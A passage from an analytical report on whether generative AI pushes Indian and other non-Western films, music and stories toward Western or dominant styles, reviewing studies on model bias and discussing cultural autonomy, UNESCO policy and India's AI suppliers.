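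A convincing study would compare several hundred recordings in one style, such as Urdu ghazal, from before 2023 with several hundred recent ones. It would use both software and expert listeners to assess what ghazal singers care about, such as how often they glide between notes, how they tune the notes and which rhythmic cycles they use. It would also separate the recent recordings made with AI generators from those made without. If both groups differed from the older recordings by the same amount, AI would be an unlikely cause. Labels already have the dated recordings, but they would also have to disclose which songs used AI, and at present they seldom do.

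## Whether AI pushes stories and images toward Western styles

The three questions about song generators, on training data, output and released work, apply to language models and image generators too. Researchers have also tested how much of a language model's text people keep.

### What language models learn from

OpenAI published the mix of training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, but not for later ones. According to *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025), general web pages made up 60% of that mix. Pages linked on the American forum Reddit made up another 22%, after OpenAI removed those not in English.

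Training language models on text in other languages does not necessarily make them less Western. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) summarises a test in which Naous and colleagues gave sixteen language models prompts with Arab settings and recorded whether they favoured Arab or Western names, foods and other items. The models scored between 40% and 65% for Western preference, where an ideal model would score near zero, and even models trained only on Arabic text favoured Western items. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning of the common sources of Arabic text.

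### One plot for 236 countries

In January 2025 Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries. The prompts asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" Indian, Ghanaian or Norwegian story, for example. Most of the stories they read had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and revives the community by organising a festival or something similar. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones learn the old dances. Some Indian heroes want to leave the village for an education, but many come back.

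The AI-generated stories contain almost no romance, and their conflicts end in reconciliation. In a Palestinian example, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, where they paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. A Hindi romance such as *Raanjhanaa*, whose hero dies in the original ending, has little in common with this plot.

It is less clear that the plot is Western. It resembles the films of the American company Hallmark. Rettberg and Wigers cite a newspaper's analysis of 424 of these, in which 40% of the heroines return to the small town where they grew up. But Hallmark films are love stories, and the model's plot has no romance. The model also did not use the plot of Norway's best-known folk tales, in which a poor boy leaves home and wins a princess and half a kingdom. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that developers remove some of the conflict when they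 filter training data and teach models to avoid harmful topics, which would take conflict out of American stories too.

The study closely examines only the stories for Norway, the United States, Israel and the Palestinians, and doesn't count how many Indian stories follow the plot. It also used short prompts with a cheap model, which show what that model writes by default rather than what a patient writer could get from the much stronger models of late 2026.

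### Indian readers check the details

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked Indians to check AI-generated stories about the places they came from. In a first round, 24 people commented on stories by GPT-4. One story, set at a wedding in Kolkata, called the floor decoration "rangoli", a word used across India, instead of the Bengali "alpana". Another described the dawn music of a Kerala temple as Carnatic, although it has its own name, *sopanam*. A third presented a *phuphaji*, the husband of a father's sister, as an aunt.

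The researchers then had 108 people from 71 places mark errors in 540 stories that six models had written in English and 13 Indian languages. They found at least one error in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story. The errors include misspellings, bad grammar and lapses of logic, so the 88% figure does not measure Westernisation. The rangoli error does flatten cultural differences, but it makes Bengal seem more like the rest of India, not more like America.

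Counting errors per story can also favor bland writing, because a story with fewer cultural details has fewer chances to get one wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but it also mentioned the fewest culturally specific items, such as dishes, garments and rituals. Its stories averaged about 46 of these items, compared with 87 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini got a smaller share of its items wrong, 4.5% compared with Llama's 8.6%.

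The models made about four times as many errors in languages with less online text, including Telugu, Malayalam and Marathi, as in English. Stories in those languages also contained fewer culturally specific items, although GPT-4 counted them and may have missed more in languages other than English. A Telugu screenwriter may therefore get better help by asking in English.

Rathore's small pilot points the same way. Claude and Gemini wrote 54 short stories in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the stories resembled authentic texts from their own tradition more than those from the other two, so the models did not write everything in one Indian style. But stories from different traditions also resembled each other, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore gives no matching score for the authentic texts, so it is unclear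 how high that is. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced stories less like the originals than English prompts did, but this may be an artefact of comparing all the stories with English translations.

### Flattening inside India

A model can also underrepresent the variety of Indian life by favoring the customs of the country's own dominant groups. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2011 census with the people in 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked the model to mention caste where relevant. The researchers sorted the castes into the government's categories, where "General" means castes outside the official lists of disadvantaged groups, roughly the upper castes.

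In the birth stories, the General castes were over-represented relative to their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were over-represented in all four states and for all three rituals. Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were almost absent from the stories, although there is plenty of digitised text by and about them. Seth and colleagues therefore suspect that models exaggerate whichever group is most common in the training data. If so, adding more stories about Muslim weddings to the data would help less than expected.

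Marriages between the broad caste groups were far more common in GPT-4's wedding stories than in reality, which suggests that the model treated caste as a label to fill in. If the bride's and groom's groups were picked independently at random, the chance of a mixed marriage would be the sum, over all groups, of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each group's share of the population. With invented shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, that is 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.16, or 62%. GPT-4's rates were close to what this formula gives for the real shares. Real families do not choose at random, and many Indian love stories are about couples whose families object to a marriage across caste.

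Films do not match the census either, which limits the comparison with it. Seth and colleagues did not measure whether weddings in Bollywood films are any less Hindu or upper-caste than GPT-4's. A writer who accepts GPT-4's defaults will still repeat the imbalance toward Hindu and upper-caste weddings, and checking only for American influence would miss it.

### An experiment with 118 writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) is the best-known test of how AI suggestions affect writers. In 2024 the researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions, of up to ten words, appeared in grey as people typed, and they could accept them by pressing a key. Everyone wrote short pieces in English about a favourite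 food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The email tested how people address a superior, which is less visible than food.

To compare two essays, the researchers used an OpenAI program that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. The researchers also trained a program to predict whether an essay's writer was Indian or American.

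| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indians' time per task | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Americans' time per task | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of nationality, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of nationality, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |

The paper reports larger productivity gains for Americans, but only per accepted suggestion. The total time saved did not differ reliably between the two groups, because Indians relied on AI more. It wrote 53% of the characters in their essays, compared with 42% in the Americans'.

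The program could hardly tell the two nationalities apart in the emails written with AI. It was right for 60% of them, and guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55%. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

AI also made essays more alike within each country, so a rise in similarity between Indian and American essays does not by itself show a move toward American writing. To find the direction, the researchers compared essays when only one group had AI. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had it and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Indian essays therefore moved further, but both effects are small and the researchers did not test the difference between them. Their significance tests also treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which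 makes the results look more certain than they are.

The essays show the kind of detail that was lost with AI. An Indian who wrote without AI described biryani cooked in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with date chutney, while one who used AI praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians who used AI chose sushi, and none of the 24 who wrote without it did. Sushi is Japanese, so "Western" here partly means popular on English-language websites, much as K-pop counted as mainstream for the song generators.

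### A later test in Japan and America

There may be no exact repeat of the experiment with a newer model. The closest later test is *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026). The paper also cites a study by Gao and colleagues that again found Indians accepting more suggestions than Americans. Sakai and colleagues had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own language, once unaided, once with a blunt AI draft and once with an apologetic, indirect one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, wrote the drafts. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

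Without AI, Japanese writers used more of these markers in their emails than Americans did. The blunt draft lowered the Japanese writers' score by 3.7 points, while the indirect draft changed it by only 0.2. The Americans' score rose by 4.9 points with the indirect draft and changed by 0.5 with the blunt one. Writers therefore moved toward the style of the draft, so a model that wrote in a Japanese style would make Americans write more like the Japanese.

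The size of the shift is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose the drafts with the greatest contrast and people kept more than 85% of the text. All three models also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would usually get one closer to local manners than the blunt draft in the experiment.

### How far writers can steer a model

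Unlike the people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a screenwriter can tell a model what she wants, but such instructions help in some cases more than others. In a study by Tao and colleagues, described by Rathore, telling GPT-4-era models to answer as someone from a given country brought their survey answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries. A substantial gap remained, and for some countries the instruction made the match worse. When Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for "another" story, General castes went from over-represented to under-represented in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed over-represented in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Some of the more varied Odisha stories featured "tribal" people without naming a tribe.

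Asking a model about a specific cultural detail works better than asking it for a finished scene. When Bhagat and colleagues turned errors in the models' stories into quiz questions, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. A writer who asks what Bengalis call the floor drawing at a wedding will often get the right word, though the same model might write "rangoli" in a full scene. But she has to know there is something to ask, and a Mumbai writer setting an episode in Manipur might miss a mistake like this one, which a Bengali would notice.

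Several professional writers who tested a storytelling tool for *Fabula* (2026) also found that characters came out white by default. One deliberately left the characters' identities unspecified and got white, middle-class people. Another said that American readers expect sparer language than South Asian readers do. A writer can quickly change a character's name, but a preference for spare dialogue is harder to spot and could matter more in a Hindi melodrama.

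### Images and video

Image generators have shown similar problems. Qadri and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that image models failed to produce cultural objects from outside the West, defaulted to dominant groups and repeated clichés. Rettberg and Wigers report that Srdarov and Leaver got harmful stereotypes when they asked for "Australian" images, even though Australia is a rich English-speaking country. These tests used still images and older models.

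For video, the evidence from Indian productions is anecdotal. Viewers' complaints about the generated *Mahabharat* are weak evidence of a Western bias, because a hero can look wrong without looking Western, and the problem may come from the studio's choices rather than the model. A better test would be to generate the same scenes, such as a Tamil wedding, a Lagos market and a Cairo café, with several models and have local people judge the clothes, faces and buildings.

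AI-generated images could influence films even when none appear on screen, because film-makers also use them for planning. If a generator's images of Rajasthani palaces are based on tourist photographs, a set designer who works from them may build a set that resembles those photographs.

### Whether films have changed

The 2024 experiment is weak evidence about screenplays because it studied short essays by online workers. They earned $2 each and had no reason to keep their own style, while several people work on a film script over many drafts. There may be no study yet that compares scripts written before and after writers began using language models.

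A study of whether writing has become more alike can easily mistake a change in length for a change in similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative Reddit users had begun to sound more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, and 81% of the apparent effect remained, so the measure had mostly picked up changes in comment length. Their survey of 31 studies found no such risk in one-off experiments that used commercial programs like the one Agarwal and colleagues chose, but found it in some comparisons over time.

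Film scripts would pose the same problem if scenes have become shorter or dialogue sparser. Shared topics can also mislead researchers, since Liu and Shu found that similarity rose whenever many people discussed the same news. Several films about Hanuman in one year would resemble each other whoever wrote them. Researchers would have to compare scripts of similar length and subject, and know which writers had used AI.

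Studies would also need to account for how much Indian cinema already borrowed from abroad. *Sholay* (1975), written by Salim Khan and Javed Akhtar, drew on Westerns and on Akira Kurosawa's *Seven Samurai*. But Khan and Akhtar chose what to take and put it into a film with songs, comedy and a widow whom custom forbids to remarry. A writer who accepts a model's default plot may not know that she has borrowed anything. Commercial films everywhere follow formulas, as Hallmark's do, but the formulas differ from one industry to another. Tamil and Hindi cinema could each remain as formulaic as ever and still lose something if both adopted the same formula.

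## What cultural autonomy means and how AI affects it

Cultural autonomy is a community's ability to decide what it makes, in what style, with what tools and on whose terms. It cannot always be judged from the finished work. Suppose two Tamil writers each deliver a script in which the heroine goes home to a small town and saves its festival. One has watched a hundred Hallmark films and wants to make a Tamil one. The other asked a language model for a plot and took the first answer. Only the first writer chose the formula, even if the scripts are identical.

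### Four kinds of control

Autonomy in this sense has four parts. Control over catalogue and likeness means deciding who may reuse a community's songs and films, and its members' voices and faces. Umm Kulthum's family claimed this control when they objected to videos that showed her singing another genre. Control over tools means being able to choose, adapt and stop using the software. Control over style means getting the intended result, even when a model tends towards something else. Control over income means having a real say in prices and revenue shares.

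People can have one kind of control without the others. The temple priest who made *Love You* decided everything about his film except how his 30 AI tools worked. Arijit Singh can get a court order against a cloning site, but his labels may still keep most of what his old recordings earn. A community can also gain control that benefits only a few of its members, as when a Tamil label recovers rights from a foreign company and shares nothing with its singers.

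Cultural diversity is the variety of works people make and can see or hear, while cultural autonomy is a community's ability to decide for itself what it makes. A streaming service could offer dramas in 22 Indian languages, all commissioned by one office in Mumbai to the same brief. This would add to diversity but leave the language communities with little autonomy. A village that sings only its grandparents' songs adds little variety, but it has autonomy because nobody else decides for it. The measured bias of song generators therefore reduces autonomy only when musicians cannot work around it.

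Protectionism means shielding local producers from outside competition with quotas, taxes or subsidies. It can support cultural autonomy, but an industry can also keep its autonomy with less protection. In 2006 South Korea halved the number of days a year cinemas had to show Korean films, from 146 to 73, and Korean film and television later found a worldwide audience.

### UNESCO's treaty and its limits

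UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) sets out the official version of the idea. Member states approved it by 148 votes to two, with four abstentions, according to UNPO's *The General Conference of UNESCO adopts Convention on Cultural Diversity* (2005). The United States voted against it and has never joined. India and China backed the negotiations, which France and Canada had pushed forward, according to French senator Morin-Desailly's *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel* (2026).

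The treaty recognizes the "sovereign right" of states to protect and promote cultural expressions on their territory. States may use regulation, subsidies and language rules, and may help independent producers get "effective access to the means of production". Those means now include computing power for generating films, so a government could cite the treaty to justify paying for a Marathi director's computing time. Other articles call for technology transfer to developing countries and encourage states to stay open to other cultures. Nobody may use the treaty to limit human rights, including "the ability of individuals to choose cultural expressions".

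However, the right belongs to states, and many of the communities with the most to lose are groups within a state. States need only "endeavour" to create conditions in which minorities and Indigenous peoples can make and distribute their own work. Enforcement is also weak. Governments in a dispute negotiate and may ask for mediation or conciliation, but a state can opt out of conciliation when it joins. The treaty leaves states' obligations under other treaties, such as trade agreements, unchanged.

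It is also unclear how much AI-made work the treaty covers. It protects expressions "whatever the means and technologies used", but defines them as the result of "the creativity of individuals, groups and societies". *Kaliyug Rising*, whose director wrote the script by hand, would surely qualify, but a devotional song that a shop owner generated from one line of text might not.

### What UNESCO has done about AI

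In June 2025 the treaty's member countries agreed to revise its guidelines for generative AI and to keep working towards a binding protocol on the digital environment, according to IFCCD, a federation of cultural organisations that campaigns for such a protocol. In February 2026 the treaty's committee recommended a protocol but gave itself more time for the guidelines (IFCCD, 2026). The member countries are due to consider a study in spring 2027 and could adopt a protocol in 2029, four years after Indian directors were trying out Google's video generator Veo 3. Governments would still have to ratify the protocol after that.

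An expert group convened by UNESCO reported in September 2025 that AI systems must respect "cultural sovereignty". The group also wanted governments to counter homogenisation by algorithms and include culture in their national AI strategies, according to *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a summary by NEMO, a network of European museums. Culture ministers meeting in Barcelona that week made AI one of two focus areas in UNESCO's *Outcome Document* (2025). However, only one of 148 AI-related goals adopted worldwide concerns culture, according to a UNESCO report quoted in Creatives Unite's *AI set to slash creators’ revenues by up to 24% by 2028*.

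UNESCO's February 2026 report forecasts that generative AI could cost music creators 24% of their revenue by 2028 and people in film and television 21%, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). The same percentages appeared in a 2024 study for CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect authors' royalties, so they are probably not an independent estimate. They are also worldwide figures, so they are little help in judging whether a Tamil composer will lose more than a French one. The report does find that 67% of people in developed countries have essential digital skills, compared with 28% in developing countries.

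According to *Artificial intelligence and cultural cooperation* (Jambu, 2026), in November 2026 UNESCO joined CULTURAI, a research project on AI in the cultural sector with eleven partners and nearly €5 million from the European Union. That funding is about half of what the Mumbai company Abundantia is putting into a single AI studio.

Supporters of new rules disagree with film-makers who want to use AI, and the disagreement affects what a protocol would do. IFCCD has serious reservations about recognising a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom. Senator Morin-Desailly wants public subsidies to go first to works that people create. The Indian government presents AI as a way for independents to enter the industry, and its Press Information Bureau writes that a film-maker without a big studio can now visualise ambitious scenes. A subsidy rule like Morin-Desailly's would help a Marathi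 singer competing with generated songs, but it would give lower priority to the priest who made *Love You*.

### Who supplies the tools

The Colombian expert Viviana Rangel told UNESCO that her region "doesn't produce this kind of technology–it consumes it", according to Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026). India both produces and consumes it. In August 2025 Google began a series of five short films with the Hindi director Shakun Batra, who used its video tools Veo 3 and Flow. Batra's company, Jouska AI, also uses the American image generator Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs for advertisements and early work on features. Microsoft provides computing power to Collective, the agency behind the AI-generated *Mahabharat*. At an AI film festival in Delhi in February 2026, an executive of the chip-maker Nvidia promised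 cheaper computing so that anyone could make something substantial, according to The Business Standard.

The table gives examples of suppliers for each job.

| Job | American | Chinese | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Midjourney, Veo, Luma | Kling, Seedance | Zee's Bullet |
| Planning shots | Midjourney | Kling | Studio Blo's KUBRIK |
| Synthetic or cloned voices | ElevenLabs, Cartesia | Fewer known users in India | Sarvam, AI Samhitha |
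| Altering lips | Several companies | Several companies | NeuralGarage's VisualDub |
| Whole songs | Suno, Udio | Mureka, ACE-Step | Mostly research systems |

Indian companies are strongest in dubbing, where local demand is large. NeuralGarage already works for big Mumbai studios, and AI Samhitha is M.G. Srinivas's voice-cloning company. KUBRIK, a storyboarding tool, is meant for directors who are not used to writing prompts. According to The Hollywood Reporter India, a director uploads a shot list and answers questions about the characters and places, and the system draws a storyboard. In music, Indian companies are far behind foreign ones. Researchers have trained Meta's MusicGen in some Hindustani style, but Collective used Suno for its invented band.

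A product can have an Indian name and still depend on technology that others control. There appears to be no public information on what data KUBRIK, VisualDub or AI Samhitha's system were trained on, or whether they are built on other companies' models. Speech is the most open area, since AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has released recordings in all 22 official languages for anyone to train on. Even a wholly Indian model usually runs on Nvidia's chips. The government's IndiaAI Mission is meant to expand computing capacity and access to data.

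Whether a studio can download a model affects its autonomy more than the model's country of origin does. A studio that rents Veo can lose access if Google withdraws it or raises the price, while one that has downloaded ACE-Step, a Chinese song generator, can keep using that version and train it further on its own recordings.

### The argument that cheap foreign tools create dependence

1. Regional film and music companies will come to need generative AI for essential work.
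2. A few foreign companies will supply most of it.
3. After some years of relying on it, the studios will no longer have the people to do the work in the old way.
4. Suppliers can then raise prices, change a model or forbid some content, and the studios will have to accept it.
5. So regional industries will lose control over their tools, and with it some control over style and income.

Studios depend little on AI if they could stop using it for a month with few delayed releases. Indian studios might be able to do this for most of their current uses, because the estimate that 80% of films use AI extensively refers to planning, and art directors can go back to sketches. A series such as *Mahabharat*, however, could not be finished without AI.

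Indian studios would not depend on foreign suppliers if they did most of their work with Indian or downloaded models. They can already use such models for lip-syncing, and nearly can for speech. They still depend on foreign suppliers to generate video and whole songs, though those suppliers include Chinese companies that compete with the American ones.

Researchers could test whether skills disappear by counting working dubbing artists, set builders and session singers every year. Narrators report losing more than half their projects, which supports the idea. Amazon's return to human casts for its anime dubs is evidence against it, but Amazon could draw on a large pool of American voice actors who were still working.

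The argument that AI suppliers have power over studios fails if studios can easily switch tools after a price rise. The makers of *Naisha* and *Maharaja in Denims* mixed or replaced tools as they went, so no single supplier seems indispensable. However, each replacement costs money, and switching would not help if all the suppliers had similar rules. Many commercial generators block graphic violence, which could affect a director making a film about a religious riot. She could measure the effect by requesting the same fifty shots from ten models and counting the refusals.

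Foreign AI generators threaten control over style more than foreign cameras did, because a generator creates the face on screen instead of recording one the director has chosen. A common argument against this concern is that Indian film-makers worked for decades with imported cameras and largely imported film stock, and nobody thought *Sholay* any less Indian for it.

When AI makes a film cheaper to produce, most of the income that local workers lose can go to the local producer rather than to the foreign suppliers people often worry about. Suppose a film would cost ₹10 crore without AI, all of it spent locally, and AI cuts this to a fifth, as Collective says it does for mythology. If a quarter of the remaining ₹2 crore goes to foreign software and computing, the suppliers get ₹50 lakh and local workers and businesses get ₹1.5 crore. Local workers and businesses have then lost ₹8.5 crore,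 of which the producer keeps ₹8 crore. The quarter is an invented figure, but at any plausible share, most of the money moves from workers to the producer and stays in the country.

APC, a network of organisations working on internet rights, uses the term "digital dispossession" for another kind of loss, in which companies train AI on local culture and return little to the people who made it. The proposed remedies conflict. South Centre, a research body of developing countries, wants rules that make companies share technology without restrictive intellectual property barriers, while IFCCD wants stronger copyright. Stronger copyright would help a Tamil label refuse to let Suno train on its music, but it would also make a Tamil rival to Suno more expensive to train.

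### The argument that cheap tools set small makers free

Google made a series with Batra and published a page about it, where he calls the "feeling of independence" a "massive unlock" for artists without backing.

1. Lack of money is the main thing that stops film-makers in smaller languages from making the films they want.
2. AI cuts the cost so far that they no longer need a studio.
3. The tools give them the film they intended.
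4. Viewers can find such films and will watch them.
5. So cheap tools free these film-makers from studios and from Hollywood's budgets.

Batra's own case supports the first premise. He is known for family dramas, and told India Today, in a profile carried by Zinio, that nobody would have given him money for an action sequence. His AI short *The Getaway Car* shows a car chase in Montreal that would otherwise have needed a crew of fifty, a stunt team and permission to close streets. Money is not the obstacle for every story, though, since *Hanuman Ansh* was a hit made on a low budget without AI.

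Researchers could test the claim about cost with full accounts that include unpaid work, which budgets such as Rahi Anil Barve's for *Mann Pishach* leave out.

The premise about intention is weaker. According to The Hollywood Reporter India, Barve used a narrator instead of spoken dialogue in *Mann Pishach* because AI was poor at faces and speech. Veo 3 produced eight-second clips, according to the same publication's *Shakun Batra Interview*. Clips that short suit a chase better than a long quarrel between a mother and son. Barve got around some of the limits by having the software rebuild what he had already filmed. Directors could test the premise by drawing every shot before generating any, then counting how many they had to drop or change.

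The premise that viewers will find independent AI films in smaller languages has the least support. The Press Information Bureau reports that a significant share of viewing on major streaming services follows the platform's recommendations, and UN News reports that opaque algorithms make some work hard to find. If these films' share of viewing had not grown after several years of cheap tools, the premise would be false. Many governments could not check this. According to Global Issues, only 48% of the countries UNESCO surveyed have systems to track what people consume online.

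Both arguments can be right about the same person. A Marathi director may stop needing the Mumbai studios and come to rely on Google. A studio can reject her story, while Google sells to anyone who pays but applies its rules to every director who uses its tool. A director no studio would back is better off with Google. The benefit is less obvious for an industry that already has its own studios, such as Tamil cinema.

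### Four hard cases

Suppose a Tamil director makes a Tamil film with an American AI model. Her only control over the tool is the choice to stop using it. She controls the story, and her contracts will determine how the income is divided. Her control over style is harder to judge, and it doesn't depend on the model's nationality. If she sets a chase in Montreal when the model could have generated Madurai just as easily, with the right buses and shopfronts, she has exercised her autonomy, even if the result looks like Hollywood. If she chose Montreal because the model kept turning Madurai into a vague "Asian city", the model's limitations partly determined her choice. If a thousand Tamil directors all freely chose Montreal, Tamil cinema would become less diverse without losing autonomy.

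*A Hindi star's clone displaces Telugu actors.* The star has agreed, the company that alters his lip movements is in Bengaluru, and Telugu viewers are happy to buy tickets. The language barrier used to protect Telugu actors, but neither they nor viewers had chosen it. Losing an audience in fair competition should not count as losing autonomy, because the concept would then amount to protectionism. Autonomy is lost when Telugu producers can no longer get their films shown on reasonable terms, for example because a Mumbai studio has booked most of the evening screenings. A state government could respond with a quota. Maharashtra has required multiplexes to show Marathi films since 2015, though this has not made Marathi cinema rich. The UNESCO treaty covers local and regional policies as well as national ones.

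A state-funded national model with one official style would make India fully independent of American companies, but it could still leave a Baul singer in Bengal worse off than Suno would. All India Radio had a long ban on the harmonium, and in 1952 the information minister, B.V. Keskar, drove film songs off the network in favour of classical music. Listeners tuned in to Radio Ceylon instead, and in 1957 All India Radio gave way and launched Vividh Bharati, a channel of popular entertainment. Keskar's policy did limited harm because listeners could switch stations. A national model would be similarly tolerable if musicians could use other models or retrain it themselves, but dangerous if public broadcasters and grant committees accepted only music made with it. India's current policy of funding computing and data for many companies carries less of this risk.

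*A folk community wants to keep its songs out of every dataset.* Copyright gives it almost no rights, because the songs are old and have no known author. The archive or label that recorded them owns the recordings and would collect any royalties under India's proposed licence, which would not let owners refuse use of their work. UN (2026) sets out the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, which gives Indigenous peoples real authority over how AI systems use their languages, knowledge and cultural materials. It describes First Nations members in Canada who are leading a speech technology project, and speakers of Taiwan's Formosan languages who are contributing recordings through Mozilla's Common Voice. Refusing to take part is as much an exercise of autonomy as these projects are, though it leaves models trained on less of the community's music. Indian folk musicians may struggle to invoke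 the principle, because India's position is that all its people are indigenous.

It can also be unclear who has the right to refuse on a community's behalf. Its elders may want ritual songs kept private, while a young singer may want to train a model on her grandmother's lullabies. The elders have a strong claim over recordings made on the understanding that outsiders would not use them, and an archive could honour that claim by contract. They have a much weaker claim over the singer's own performances, because stopping her would deny her the control that the community is asking others to respect.
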